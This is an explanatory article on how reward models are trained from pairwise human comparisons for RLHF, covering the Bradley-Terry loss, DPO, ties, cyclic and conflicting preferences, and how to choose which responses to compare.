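# Training reward models on pairwise comparisons: how they generalise from preference pairs, and where they fail

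## What a reward model is and why it is trained on comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number scoring how good the response is. Companies that build chatbots use reward models to train language models on tasks where nobody can write down a rule for quality, such as summarising a stranger's post or declining a request without preaching. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with the response a judge preferred. Training adjusts the network until the preferred response tends to get the higher score. The full procedure, from collecting the judgements to retraining the language model on the scores, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

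### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert starts with a request that has no right answer, a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Suppose a developer wants a language model to handle such requests better. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions (here, the words). By this stage the developer has normally fine-tuned it on example answers that people wrote, so it can already produce a passable poem. Say it writes the two that Lambert shows. In one, the fish circles a small round bowl and resolves to find new joys. In the other, it has a three-second memory and hopes for fresh flakes. A judge picks one, and the developer stores the prompt and both poems, one marked chosen and the other rejected, as a preference pair.

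The judge may be a contractor, a user of the product or another language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the last arrangement, in which people write a rubric and a language model applies it to produce the labels. Some pairs need no judge. If the prompt says to answer in lowercase, the developer can sample one response with that instruction and one without it, use a few lines of code to confirm which one complies, and mark that one as chosen.

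In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made a reward model from a fine-tuned language model. They removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next word, and trained the rest to output one number, the response's score. Training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and paying a person to judge all of it would be prohibitively expensive, so the reward model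 does the judging instead.

The simplest way to use the scores leaves the policy as it is. In best-of-n, the developer draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The more ambitious way changes the policy, with a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more probable. Here developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward for a response y to a prompt x as

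$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score, the two π's are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give to the response, and β sets the price. Suppose the policy has come to favour some goldfish poem about 22,000 times as strongly as the starting model did. The logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so with β at 0.1 the poem pays a charge of one point, and it has to score more than a point above what the starting model would have offered to be worth the move. (Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, hence the name.) Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained.

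Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate network. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: for any reward function, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Run backwards, the same formula assigns a reward to every response under any given policy:

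$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two responses to one prompt meet. This is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues put it where the reward model's score would stand in the pairwise loss, and trained the policy on the preference pairs directly. The attraction is easy to see, since a badly trained reward model can ruin the policy that learns from it, a risk that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives as the motive for looking elsewhere. But DPO still learns from a finite set of pairs, and whatever those pairs leave out is missing for DPO too.

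### Why a choice and not a mark

The network is trained on comparisons rather than marks out of ten because a mark depends on the judge's scale as well as the judgement. A strict marker and a lenient one can disagree on every mark and still agree on every ranking. The same person's scale also changes from day to day. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that someone comparing two handwriting samples in a generous mood may find more excellence than usual in both. That would raise both marks, but an increase shared by both samples doesn't affect the choice between them.

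Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots and game-playing agents, used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested comparisons without people, using a program that knew the true reward of each clip of behaviour. The program reported either which of two clips had done better or the exact totals. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, although exact totals contain more information. Their explanation was that rewards on those tasks vary greatly in size, which makes the exact number harder to predict than the winner. On Atari games, where they had already reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. So part of the case for comparisons depends on how much rewards vary in size, rather than on human inconsistency.

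Choosing is also easier than writing. Lambert says that people and models can tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. This matters commercially because a contractor who can't write a good sonnet can still supply useful data by comparing sonnets.

Labellers can also produce many comparisons at once by ranking several responses. Ouyang and colleagues had theirs rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent judgements. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this overlap caused the reward model to overfit within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt together in one training step fixed the problem.

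A choice between two responses doesn't record how much better the winner was. The record is the same whether a good poem narrowly beats another good poem, a good poem beats gibberish, or one terrible poem beats another. Some interfaces ask for the strength of the preference (the one for Anthropic's early Claude models had eight steps and no tie), but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the answer to chosen and rejected before training.

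A comparison also doesn't record why the annotator preferred one response. In one of Lambert's examples, the annotator prefers a reply that adds how long Paris has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower over the one-word answer "Paris". The annotator may have liked the extra facts or the friendlier tone, or taken the longer text as a sign of more effort. The preference is consistent with all three explanations, so data like this can lead to length bias, a reward model's tendency to score long responses higher than they deserve. The annotator's views on honesty, tone, format and usefulness are all combined into a single score.

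### From handwriting to InstructGPT

The method is about a century old. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He noticed that judges sometimes change their verdict when they see the same pair again, and he used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart two samples are. Two samples are close together if each wins about half the time, and the distance grows as one wins more often. In his simplest case, a sample that wins 84% of the time is about 1.4 units above its rival, where the unit is how much the impression made by a single sample varies from one occasion to the next.

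Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley recalls that he came to the problem through taste tests, where there is no natural scale and a taster tires after a few samples. In one of their first examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Bradley says that Ernst Zermelo apparently proposed the same model in 1929, for chess, and that Thurstone's model and his own give very similar results in practice.

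All of this work estimated a separate score for each item from that item's contests. Learning to rank, the branch of machine learning behind search engines, instead computed the score from an item's features, so a search engine could rank a page that no one had judged. Stiennon and colleagues name this field as the source of their reward modelling. A modern reward model likewise computes its score from the whole text of the response.

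Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their raters chose between pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, made in under an hour. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues used the same method to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and released a dataset of about 64,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

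InstructGPT extended the method in 2022 from one task to the full range of prompts customers submitted, with about 40 contractors as judges. Their judgements were noisy. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. To test the reward models, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. On labels this noisy, no reward model could have come near 100%. The small drop suggests that the models generalise to new raters, at least those hired by the same firm for the same job. It is little evidence of how they handle new kinds of response, and neither accuracy figure describes today's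 reward models.

### Reward models in 2026

A reward model is now one of several ways to score a policy's responses or train on preferences. Where software can check the answer, as with a maths problem or a program that has to pass tests, developers can reward the policy for passing the check, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert, in a lecture that covers events of 2026, reserves preferences for questions that have no such check, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Developers can also use a rubric grader, a language model that marks a response against a written list of criteria. This requires no preference pairs, but it does require someone who can write the list. DPO suits developers who have pairs but don't want to train or run a separate reward model. It is hard to tell from outside how much the leading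 laboratories use each method. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of post-training (everything done to a language model after its initial training on raw text). Very few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developer gathered it, and he names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Human comparisons are still in demand. Arena, a company that grew out of a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launching a paid testing service, though its customers are buying evaluation, not training data.

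### Scoring what nobody compared

A model trained on pairwise comparisons can rank two items that nobody compared directly. In a taste test in Bradley's review, with data from 1960, tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but none between the third and fourth. Version three beat version one in 39 of 54 tastings, and version four beat version one in 34 of 57. Against version two, which was strong, version three won 17 of 63 and version four won 11 of 58. Version three did better against both opponents, and the model's fitted scores imply that it would beat version four about 62% of the time.

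That inference assumes that a single scale lies behind all the choices. Bradley's check gave no reason to doubt this for the pairs that were compared, but it could not test the missing pair. The inference also requires that the comparisons leave no group of items cut off from the rest.

Nobody has compared a language model's new response with any other, so the reward model can score it only from the features it shares with responses that people did compare. Those responses may well be of a different kind. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from policies that had only been fine-tuned on examples, but the reward model had to score responses from a policy that reinforcement learning was changing. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that their own reward model had seen little data, from a fairly narrow range of summaries. They also said it was unclear how far a policy could be optimised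 against the model's scores before they became useless, a problem known as over-optimisation.

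## What the pairwise loss learns and what it leaves open

A preference pair affects a reward model only through its margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers response y to response y′, given a prompt x, is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

where r is the score. In terms of odds, a difference of m means that the judge prefers y by e^m to 1, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The formula also follows from an idea close to Thurstone's, that the impression a response makes is its score plus some random variation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a proof that the Bradley-Terry model results when the variation has the lopsided bell shape of a Gumbel distribution.

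### The loss and its gradient

Training looks for the scores that make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. Each pair then contributes

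$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The slope of this curve is −(1 − σ(m)), so the gradient with respect to the network's weights θ is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r(x, y_c) - \nabla_\theta r(x, y_r)\big)$$

A training step moves the weights against the gradient, which widens the margin m. The factor 1 − σ(m) scales the pair's effect on the weights, and it equals the probability the model currently gives to the outcome the judge did not pick.

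Suppose the reward model scores the chosen goldfish poem 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The margin is 0.8, the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 0.69, the loss is 0.371 and the gradient weight is 0.31. If the judge had picked the other poem, the margin would have been −0.8 and the gradient weight would have been 0.69, more than twice as large.

| Margin | Predicted chance of the judge's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
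|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.049 | 0.95 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.171 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly affect training, while those it orders wrongly by a wide margin have close to the maximum effect, even when the judge mislabelled them. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another less than 75% of the time, so a dataset like theirs contains many labels that another judge would have reversed.

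The pairwise loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses' scores grows, but it never reaches zero. If one response beats another every time they are compared, no finite margin minimises the loss, and more training always widens the gap. Most preference datasets record only one verdict per pair, so this applies to each pair taken alone. Conflict between pairs limits the scores, because the network computes them from features that many responses share, and a feature of the preferred response in one pair also appears in the rejected response in another. A thousand single verdicts on different pairs can therefore act like a thousand verdicts on one comparison between two features. This lets a reward model estimate probabilities even when no pair was judged twice, but the estimates are only as good as the shared features' description of what the judges were responding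 to.

### Scores that compare only within a prompt

Adding 5 to both poems' scores gives 6.2 and 5.4. The margin is still 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the gradient weight don't change. The same holds if the added constant differs from prompt to prompt. Comparisons of responses to one prompt therefore determine that prompt's scores only up to an added constant, and comparisons for other prompts don't help determine that constant.

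The pairwise loss doesn't constrain the overall level of a network's scores for each prompt, so a poem with a score of 3 need not be better than a tax explanation with a score of 1. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which ranks responses to a single prompt. It also doesn't affect the ideal policy under a KL penalty, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes any constant added to all of a prompt's scores. The unconstrained level matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every response in a large dataset that scores above 2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists the lack of a trustworthy threshold among its main criticisms of Bradley-Terry reward models.

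Its remedy replaces the single score with a probability distribution over a fixed list of ratings, and adds labels of good, normal or bad to some of the data. The labels require extra annotation, but they tie parts of the scale to levels of quality. Comparisons alone wouldn't do this, because moving both responses up by one rating doesn't change the chance that one outranks the other, as long as both stay within the scale. Across four model sizes, the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than a point in either direction. This is roughly what one would expect, since accuracy at ranking responses doesn't measure whether ratings correspond to fixed levels of quality.

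The margin between two responses' scores measures how reliably judges can tell them apart, not how much the difference matters. A margin of 2 means that judges pick the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. A glaring spelling mistake in an otherwise identical answer might produce a margin of 3, while a subtle bug that ruins a program might produce one of 0.3 because few judges notice it. Fixing the spelling would then raise a policy's reward ten times as much as fixing the bug.

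### Why the loss is contrastive

Multiplying the top and bottom of the logistic function by the same quantity gives

$$\sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}}$$

which is a softmax over two options, the function that classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. The reward model is in effect training as a classifier that has to pick the chosen response out of a line-up of two. This makes the loss a contrastive objective, one that depends on how a preferred example scores relative to others and not on its score alone.

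It has two well-known relatives. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, trains a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. If there are equal amounts of each, the ideal classifier's log-odds for an example equal the logarithm of how many times more probable the example is as data than as noise. InfoNCE, a loss from 2018 that is common in learning representations of images and text, uses one matching example and several that don't match, and applies a softmax to find the match:

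$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The InfoNCE loss with a single non-matching example is the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change either loss, but it does change the noise-contrastive estimation loss, because that method classifies each example separately.

Features that two responses share tend to cancel in the pairwise loss. If the reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, the gradient depends only on the features that differ between the responses. For example, if both answers give the same wrong date for a battle and the judge prefers the one with the clearer opening, the pair doesn't teach the model to penalise wrong dates. The model can learn that only from pairs in which one answer has the right date.

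### A ratio between two piles of text

The link to noise-contrastive estimation suggests what the learned score might be. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked it out without assuming that any true quality score exists. They start from the distribution of the data. Suppose that for each prompt the chosen response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes, independently, from a distribution p₋. Now take two particular responses, y and y′. The data contain them with y as the winner in proportion to p₊(y)p₋(y′), and with y′ as the winner in proportion to p₊(y′)p₋(y). Dividing gives the odds that y wins:

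$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)} = \frac{p_+(y)/p_-(y)}{p_+(y')/p_-(y')}$$

The logarithm of these odds is a difference between two numbers, one for each response, which is the form that the Bradley-Terry model requires. The score is therefore

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

plus any constant for the prompt. DPO's implicit reward has a similar form, with the trained policy on top and the starting model underneath.

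Suppose bulleted answers make up 60% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, and format is the only feature the reward model can detect. A bulleted answer scores ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, and a plain one scores ln(0.4/0.8), or −0.69. Bullets therefore raise the score by 1.79, or ln 6. Counting pairs gives the same result. A bulleted answer beats a plain one in 48% of pairs and loses to one in 8%, so the odds in favour of bullets are 6 to 1, and the log of those odds is ln 6. In the other 44% of pairs, both answers have the same format, so those pairs don't affect how much bullets raise the score.

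The calculation doesn't depend on why the chosen pile has more bullets. The bonus is 1.79 whether readers like them or the better of two writers happens to use them. The score is high for whatever is more typical of chosen text than of rejected text, so an excellent kind of answer that appears equally often in both piles scores zero.

The bonus also depends on how the responses are paired. Suppose bullets still appear in 60% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the developer never pairs two bulleted answers, the bulleted answer wins in 60 pairs out of 100 and loses in 20, so the odds drop to 3 to 1 and the bonus falls to 1.10. If the developer instead pairs every bulleted rejected answer with a bulleted chosen one, bullets win in 40 pairs and never lose, and the bonus grows for as long as training continues. A developer therefore can't tell how large a bonus the reward model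 will learn for a feature just by counting how often it appears in chosen and rejected answers.

Pukdee and colleagues point out that a developer can make the chosen and rejected responses independent by using separate generators for good and bad responses, and that editing a rejected response to produce the chosen one makes them dependent. Separate generators make the mathematics cleaner, but the score then measures how closely a response resembles the good generator's output, including any unwanted traits.

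### The closest fit when no scores are right

With only two kinds of response, some margin between their scores always reproduces the observed odds, but with three there may be no scores that fit. If judges prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model implies that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1. If they actually prefer A to C by 3 to 1, they still rank the responses consistently, but no set of scores reproduces all three odds.

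Pukdee and colleagues prove what training finds in such cases. Write ω for the real rate at which y beats y′. Leaving aside constants that don't depend on the scores, the loss over the whole distribution equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\omega \,\|\, \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big) \Big]$$

The term inside the brackets measures how far the predicted win rate is from the real one, and it is zero only when they match. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores matches every win rate, training on enough data finds it. Otherwise, training finds the scores with the smallest average discrepancy, which is called a projection onto the Bradley-Terry family.

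They tested this on a toy problem with 16 items and a small neural network. One set of simulated preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. The other violated it, but its closest Bradley-Terry fit had the same scores. In both cases the learned scores moved towards those scores as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072. The error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points on the preferences that followed the model, but only to 6.6 points on those that violated it. More data brought the network closer to the best Bradley-Terry fit, but could not remove the error in that fit.

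The guarantee covers only pairs compared in the data. How fast the estimates improve depends on the size of the margins and how well the comparisons connect the responses. A developer can influence both when collecting pairs.

### Cycles

The clearest example of preferences that the model cannot fit is a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives every response the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. If the data instead compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, training fits that pair more closely at the expense of the other two. The fitted scores put A 0.71 above B, with C halfway between. The model then predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, close to the actual 70%, but it gets the other two preferences backwards, predicting that A beats C and C beats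 B, each 59% of the time.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) objects to scalar rewards because they force responses into a single order, and cites psychological work back to 1969 on people whose own choices are intransitive.

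One solution is a network that reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first one wins. It can represent cyclic preferences, but it has to run on 2,016 pairs to rank 64 responses, and it may give inconsistent answers when the two responses are swapped. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes the general preference model, which reads each response once, turns it into a vector, and computes every preference from the vectors. Ranking 64 responses then takes 64 runs, as many as an ordinary reward model needs.

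Vectors can represent a cycle of preferences. In two dimensions, each response can be drawn as an arrow from a common centre, with the probability that one response beats another given by σ of the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. If three arrows of length one are spaced evenly around a circle, the angle from each arrow to the next is 120 degrees, its sine is 0.87, and σ(0.87) is 0.70. Each response then beats the next 70% of the time, and the third beats the first at the same rate.

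The general preference model predicts cyclic preferences well, while a Bradley-Terry model does no better than guessing on them. The paper also reports gains of up to 9.1% on RewardBench, a public set of test pairs for reward models, and of up to 8.3% on tests of the policies trained with it. Those gains are weak evidence that cycles matter in ordinary use, since RewardBench consists of separate pairs, which can't form a cycle. The drawback is that the developer can no longer score a response on its own, only relative to another response, so anyone training a policy on such a model also has to decide which responses to compare against.

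### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. If the interface forces a choice, a judge who likes two responses equally has to pick one. Over many judges, the picks would average out to half and half, which is the right result for two equal responses. With one judge per pair, the dataset records that judge's pick as an ordinary win. If judges tend to settle near-ties by some trivial cue, such as length, the errors don't average out and the reward model learns the cue.

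If judges can declare a tie, the developer has to decide how to use it in training. The simple options are to drop the tie or to count it as half a win for each side. Suppose one kind of response beats another in 60% of comparisons, loses 10% and ties 30%. Dropping the ties gives odds of 6 to 1 and a margin of 1.79, while splitting them gives odds of 3 to 1 (75% against 25%) and a margin of 1.10. Dropping ties also discards any pair that always ties, although such a pair is good evidence that the two scores should be equal.

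Statisticians worked out more principled versions decades ago. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, adds a threshold. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains the motive as a judge whose perception isn't sharp enough to detect small differences. With a threshold η, the better response wins with probability σ(m − η), the worse one wins with probability σ(−m − η), and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. At a margin of 0.8 and a threshold of 1, that is 45% wins, 14% losses and 41% ties. Davidson's model, from 1970, gives the three outcomes probabilities in the ratio

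$$e^{s_1} : e^{s_2} : \nu\, e^{(s_1 + s_2)/2}$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores and ν sets how common ties are. With ν at 1, the same margin gives 47% wins, 21% losses and 32% ties. Here the odds of a win against a loss are still e^m, as in the original model, which isn't true of Rao and Kupper's version. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) credits Davidson's with preserving the axiom of choice from which the Bradley-Terry model follows.

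Either model gives a tie-aware loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of whatever the judge reported. For a tie, that loss is lowest when the margin is zero, so a tied pair pulls its two scores together. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both models to DPO. Each model adds only one parameter but needs data that records ties, which few datasets keep. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a tie-aware reward model but had no ties from human judges to test it on. When *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tried several treatments of ties, Davidson's model, despite its better theory, fitted clearly worse than the crude ones, which surprised the paper's authors. That paper compared learning algorithms rather than chatbot replies, so its result is only a reason to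 test a tie model before relying on it.

### Users who disagree

A win rate near one half can come from a single judge who sees no difference between two responses, or from two groups of users who want opposite things. A reward model with one score per response can't distinguish the two cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a family of models can fit every individual and still not fit the population. For example, the average of several logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve.

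The averaging can reverse a ranking. Take two replies to a question about a common medicine, one of which adds a warning about a drug interaction. For 30% of users the warning matters a great deal, and they put that reply 4 points ahead. The other 70% find it mildly annoying and put it 1 point behind. On average the reply with the warning is half a point better. But the first group chooses it 98% of the time and the second group 27% of the time, so it wins only 48% of comparisons and gets the lower score. A user who cares enormously still casts only one vote, and past a certain point stronger feelings hardly change the vote. (The example assumes that one user's points are worth as much as another's, which is itself debatable.)

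Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad this can get. In their model each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and compares responses by a personal Bradley-Terry model in which a number k sets how decisively utility differences show up in choices. Distortion is the highest average utility that a policy could achieve, divided by what the trained policy does achieve, in the worst case. If each user supplies a single comparison, no method of any kind can guarantee a distortion below

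$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

even with unlimited users. Suppose a user picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. Then k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, which means that the best guarantee available is 43% of the achievable average utility.

RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a KL penalty, its guaranteed distortion at the same k is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. When the policy has to stay near its starting model, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k. If the choice of one response in a pair depends on the choice of the other, the distortion has no upper bound. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this setting, so these results hold for it too.

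The exponential case depends on which pairs the data contain. Gölz and colleagues use a construction with three responses, which can be illustrated with k at 4.6. Suppose 4% of users assign a utility of 1 to response *b* and 0 to the others, while the remaining 96% assign 1 to *c*, 0.22 to *a* and 0 to *b*. The average utility is 0.21 for *a* and 0.04 for *b*. Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons involving *a* or *b* are against *c*. Because 4% of users strongly prefer *b*, it wins 4.9% of the time, while *a* wins 4.6%, so *b* gets the higher score. Users would choose *a* over *b* 70% of the time, but direct comparisons between them are too rare in the data to change this ranking, as the projection result predicts. If the starting model almost never produces *c*, the policy has to choose between *a* and *b*, and the reward model favours *b*.

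This example is a contrived worst case. The fitted scores differ by only 0.08, so with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, a policy that started with a and b equally likely would end up favouring b by a little over two to one. In the theorem itself, the policy instead has a fixed limit on how far it can drift from the starting model, and it goes all the way to that limit in favouring b.

The recommended alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the single score. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy that stays equally close to the starting model. Its distortion matches the theoretical limit for any starting model and any way of sampling the pairs. But the developer has to estimate win rates between pairs of responses and solve a game between two policies, and has no score for ranking responses. The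 guarantee also covers only the average across users, so a policy that meets it can still serve a minority badly.

Nash learning's advantage may be smaller in practice than these bounds suggest. The exponential result relies on comparisons between responses whose mix is very different from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the starting model itself writes the responses being compared. InstructGPT's training was close to that case, since most of its comparisons came from policies much like its starting model.

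## Choosing which responses to compare

A developer collecting preference pairs must decide which prompts to use, which models write the responses, how far apart the two responses should be, who picks the winner and how many pairs to pay for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, suggests using 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, some from real users and some synthetic, and collecting four to eight responses to each from several models. This should yield 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. At the handbook's price of $2 to $5 per human comparison, 100,000 pairs would cost at least $200,000. The handbook's figures are rules of thumb, and the research behind the individual decisions is uneven.

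### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues put bounds on how fast a reward model learns the right ranking. The bounds depend on the true margins between responses and on connectivity, a measure of how well the comparisons link the responses to one another.

A reward model can make larger errors on pairs with wider margins and still rank them correctly. If the true margin is m* and the model learns m̂, the ranking is correct as long as |m̂ − m*| is smaller than |m*|. An error of 0.5 can't reverse the ranking when the true margin is 2, but it can when the true margin is 0.2.

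Connectivity limits how large the error gets. Take any two ways of scoring, f and g, that the network could represent, and write m_f and m_g for the margins they give. Connectivity is

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(m_f - m_g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)}$$

The top of the fraction measures how much f and g disagree about the pairs that judges compared. The bottom measures how much they disagree about the responses the model will have to rank, ignoring any constant added to a whole prompt. If λ is close to zero, two quite different scorings of the test responses fit the comparisons almost equally well, and the data can't decide between them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to a constant,

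$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\hat m - m^*)^2\big] \lesssim \frac{C_n}{\lambda}$$

where C_n grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks as the number of pairs n grows. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound on the error. Putting the two quantities together gives, for any threshold k and some constant D,

$$\text{accuracy} \ \ge\ \Pr\big(|m^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2 \lambda}$$

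Accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a true margin of k or more, minus a penalty for estimation error. Suppose 80% of test pairs have a true margin of at least 1 and the penalty at k = 1 is 10 percentage points. The model then ranks at least 70% of pairs correctly, and doubling the connectivity would raise that minimum to 75%. Both bounds assume that the network can represent the true scores.

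They tested this on their toy problem with 16 items. First they kept the true ranking but spaced the scores evenly, which makes the smallest gap as wide as possible. The network then ranked the items much more accurately from small samples, but the advantage faded as the data grew. Next they kept the true scores and varied the rejected responses, from mostly very poor items to mostly very good ones. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, although high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Finally they chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity, which improved accuracy when margins were large but couldn't make up for margins that were too small.

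These results don't give developers a procedure for choosing which responses to compare. Developers can't measure the true margins in advance, because the margins depend on the true scores they are trying to learn. Pukdee and colleagues also leave open how to raise connectivity in a real dataset.

### Two groups with no link

Suppose two models each write three poems about goldfish, and the developer asks judges to compare only poems by the same model. In this drawing, a line joins two poems that judges have compared.

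```
   A ------- B             D ------- E
    \       /               \       /
     \     /                 \     /
      \   /                   \   /
        C                       F

   first model             second model
```

Suppose the best-fitting scores are 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, and the same for D, E and F. Adding 100 to the scores of D, E and F, or subtracting 100 from them, changes none of the six margins, so the loss stays the same. But adding puts every poem by the second model above every poem by the first, and subtracting puts them all below. A million more judgements on the same six pairs would give precise estimates of the margins within each group, but the two sets of scores would still fit equally well.

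When each response has its own score, connectivity is the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from how often each pair appears. For the two separate triangles, it is zero. Adding a line from C to D and spreading the judgements evenly over the seven lines raises it to 0.38. Comparing all 15 possible pairs equally often raises it to 2.4, so the error bound for the same number of judgements is less than a sixth as large as with the seven lines. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a dataset in which six models answer each prompt and all 15 pairs of answers are included.

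A reward model can learn to rank one model's responses against another's even if no training pair contains both, because the responses share features. If rhyming poems win in both models' pairs and the second model rhymes more often, the reward model will tend to favour the second model's poems. But the comparisons don't determine the reward for a feature that never differs within a pair. If the first model writes only in French and the second only in English, how the reward model scores French relative to English depends on the network's initial weights.

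### Comparing answers to different prompts

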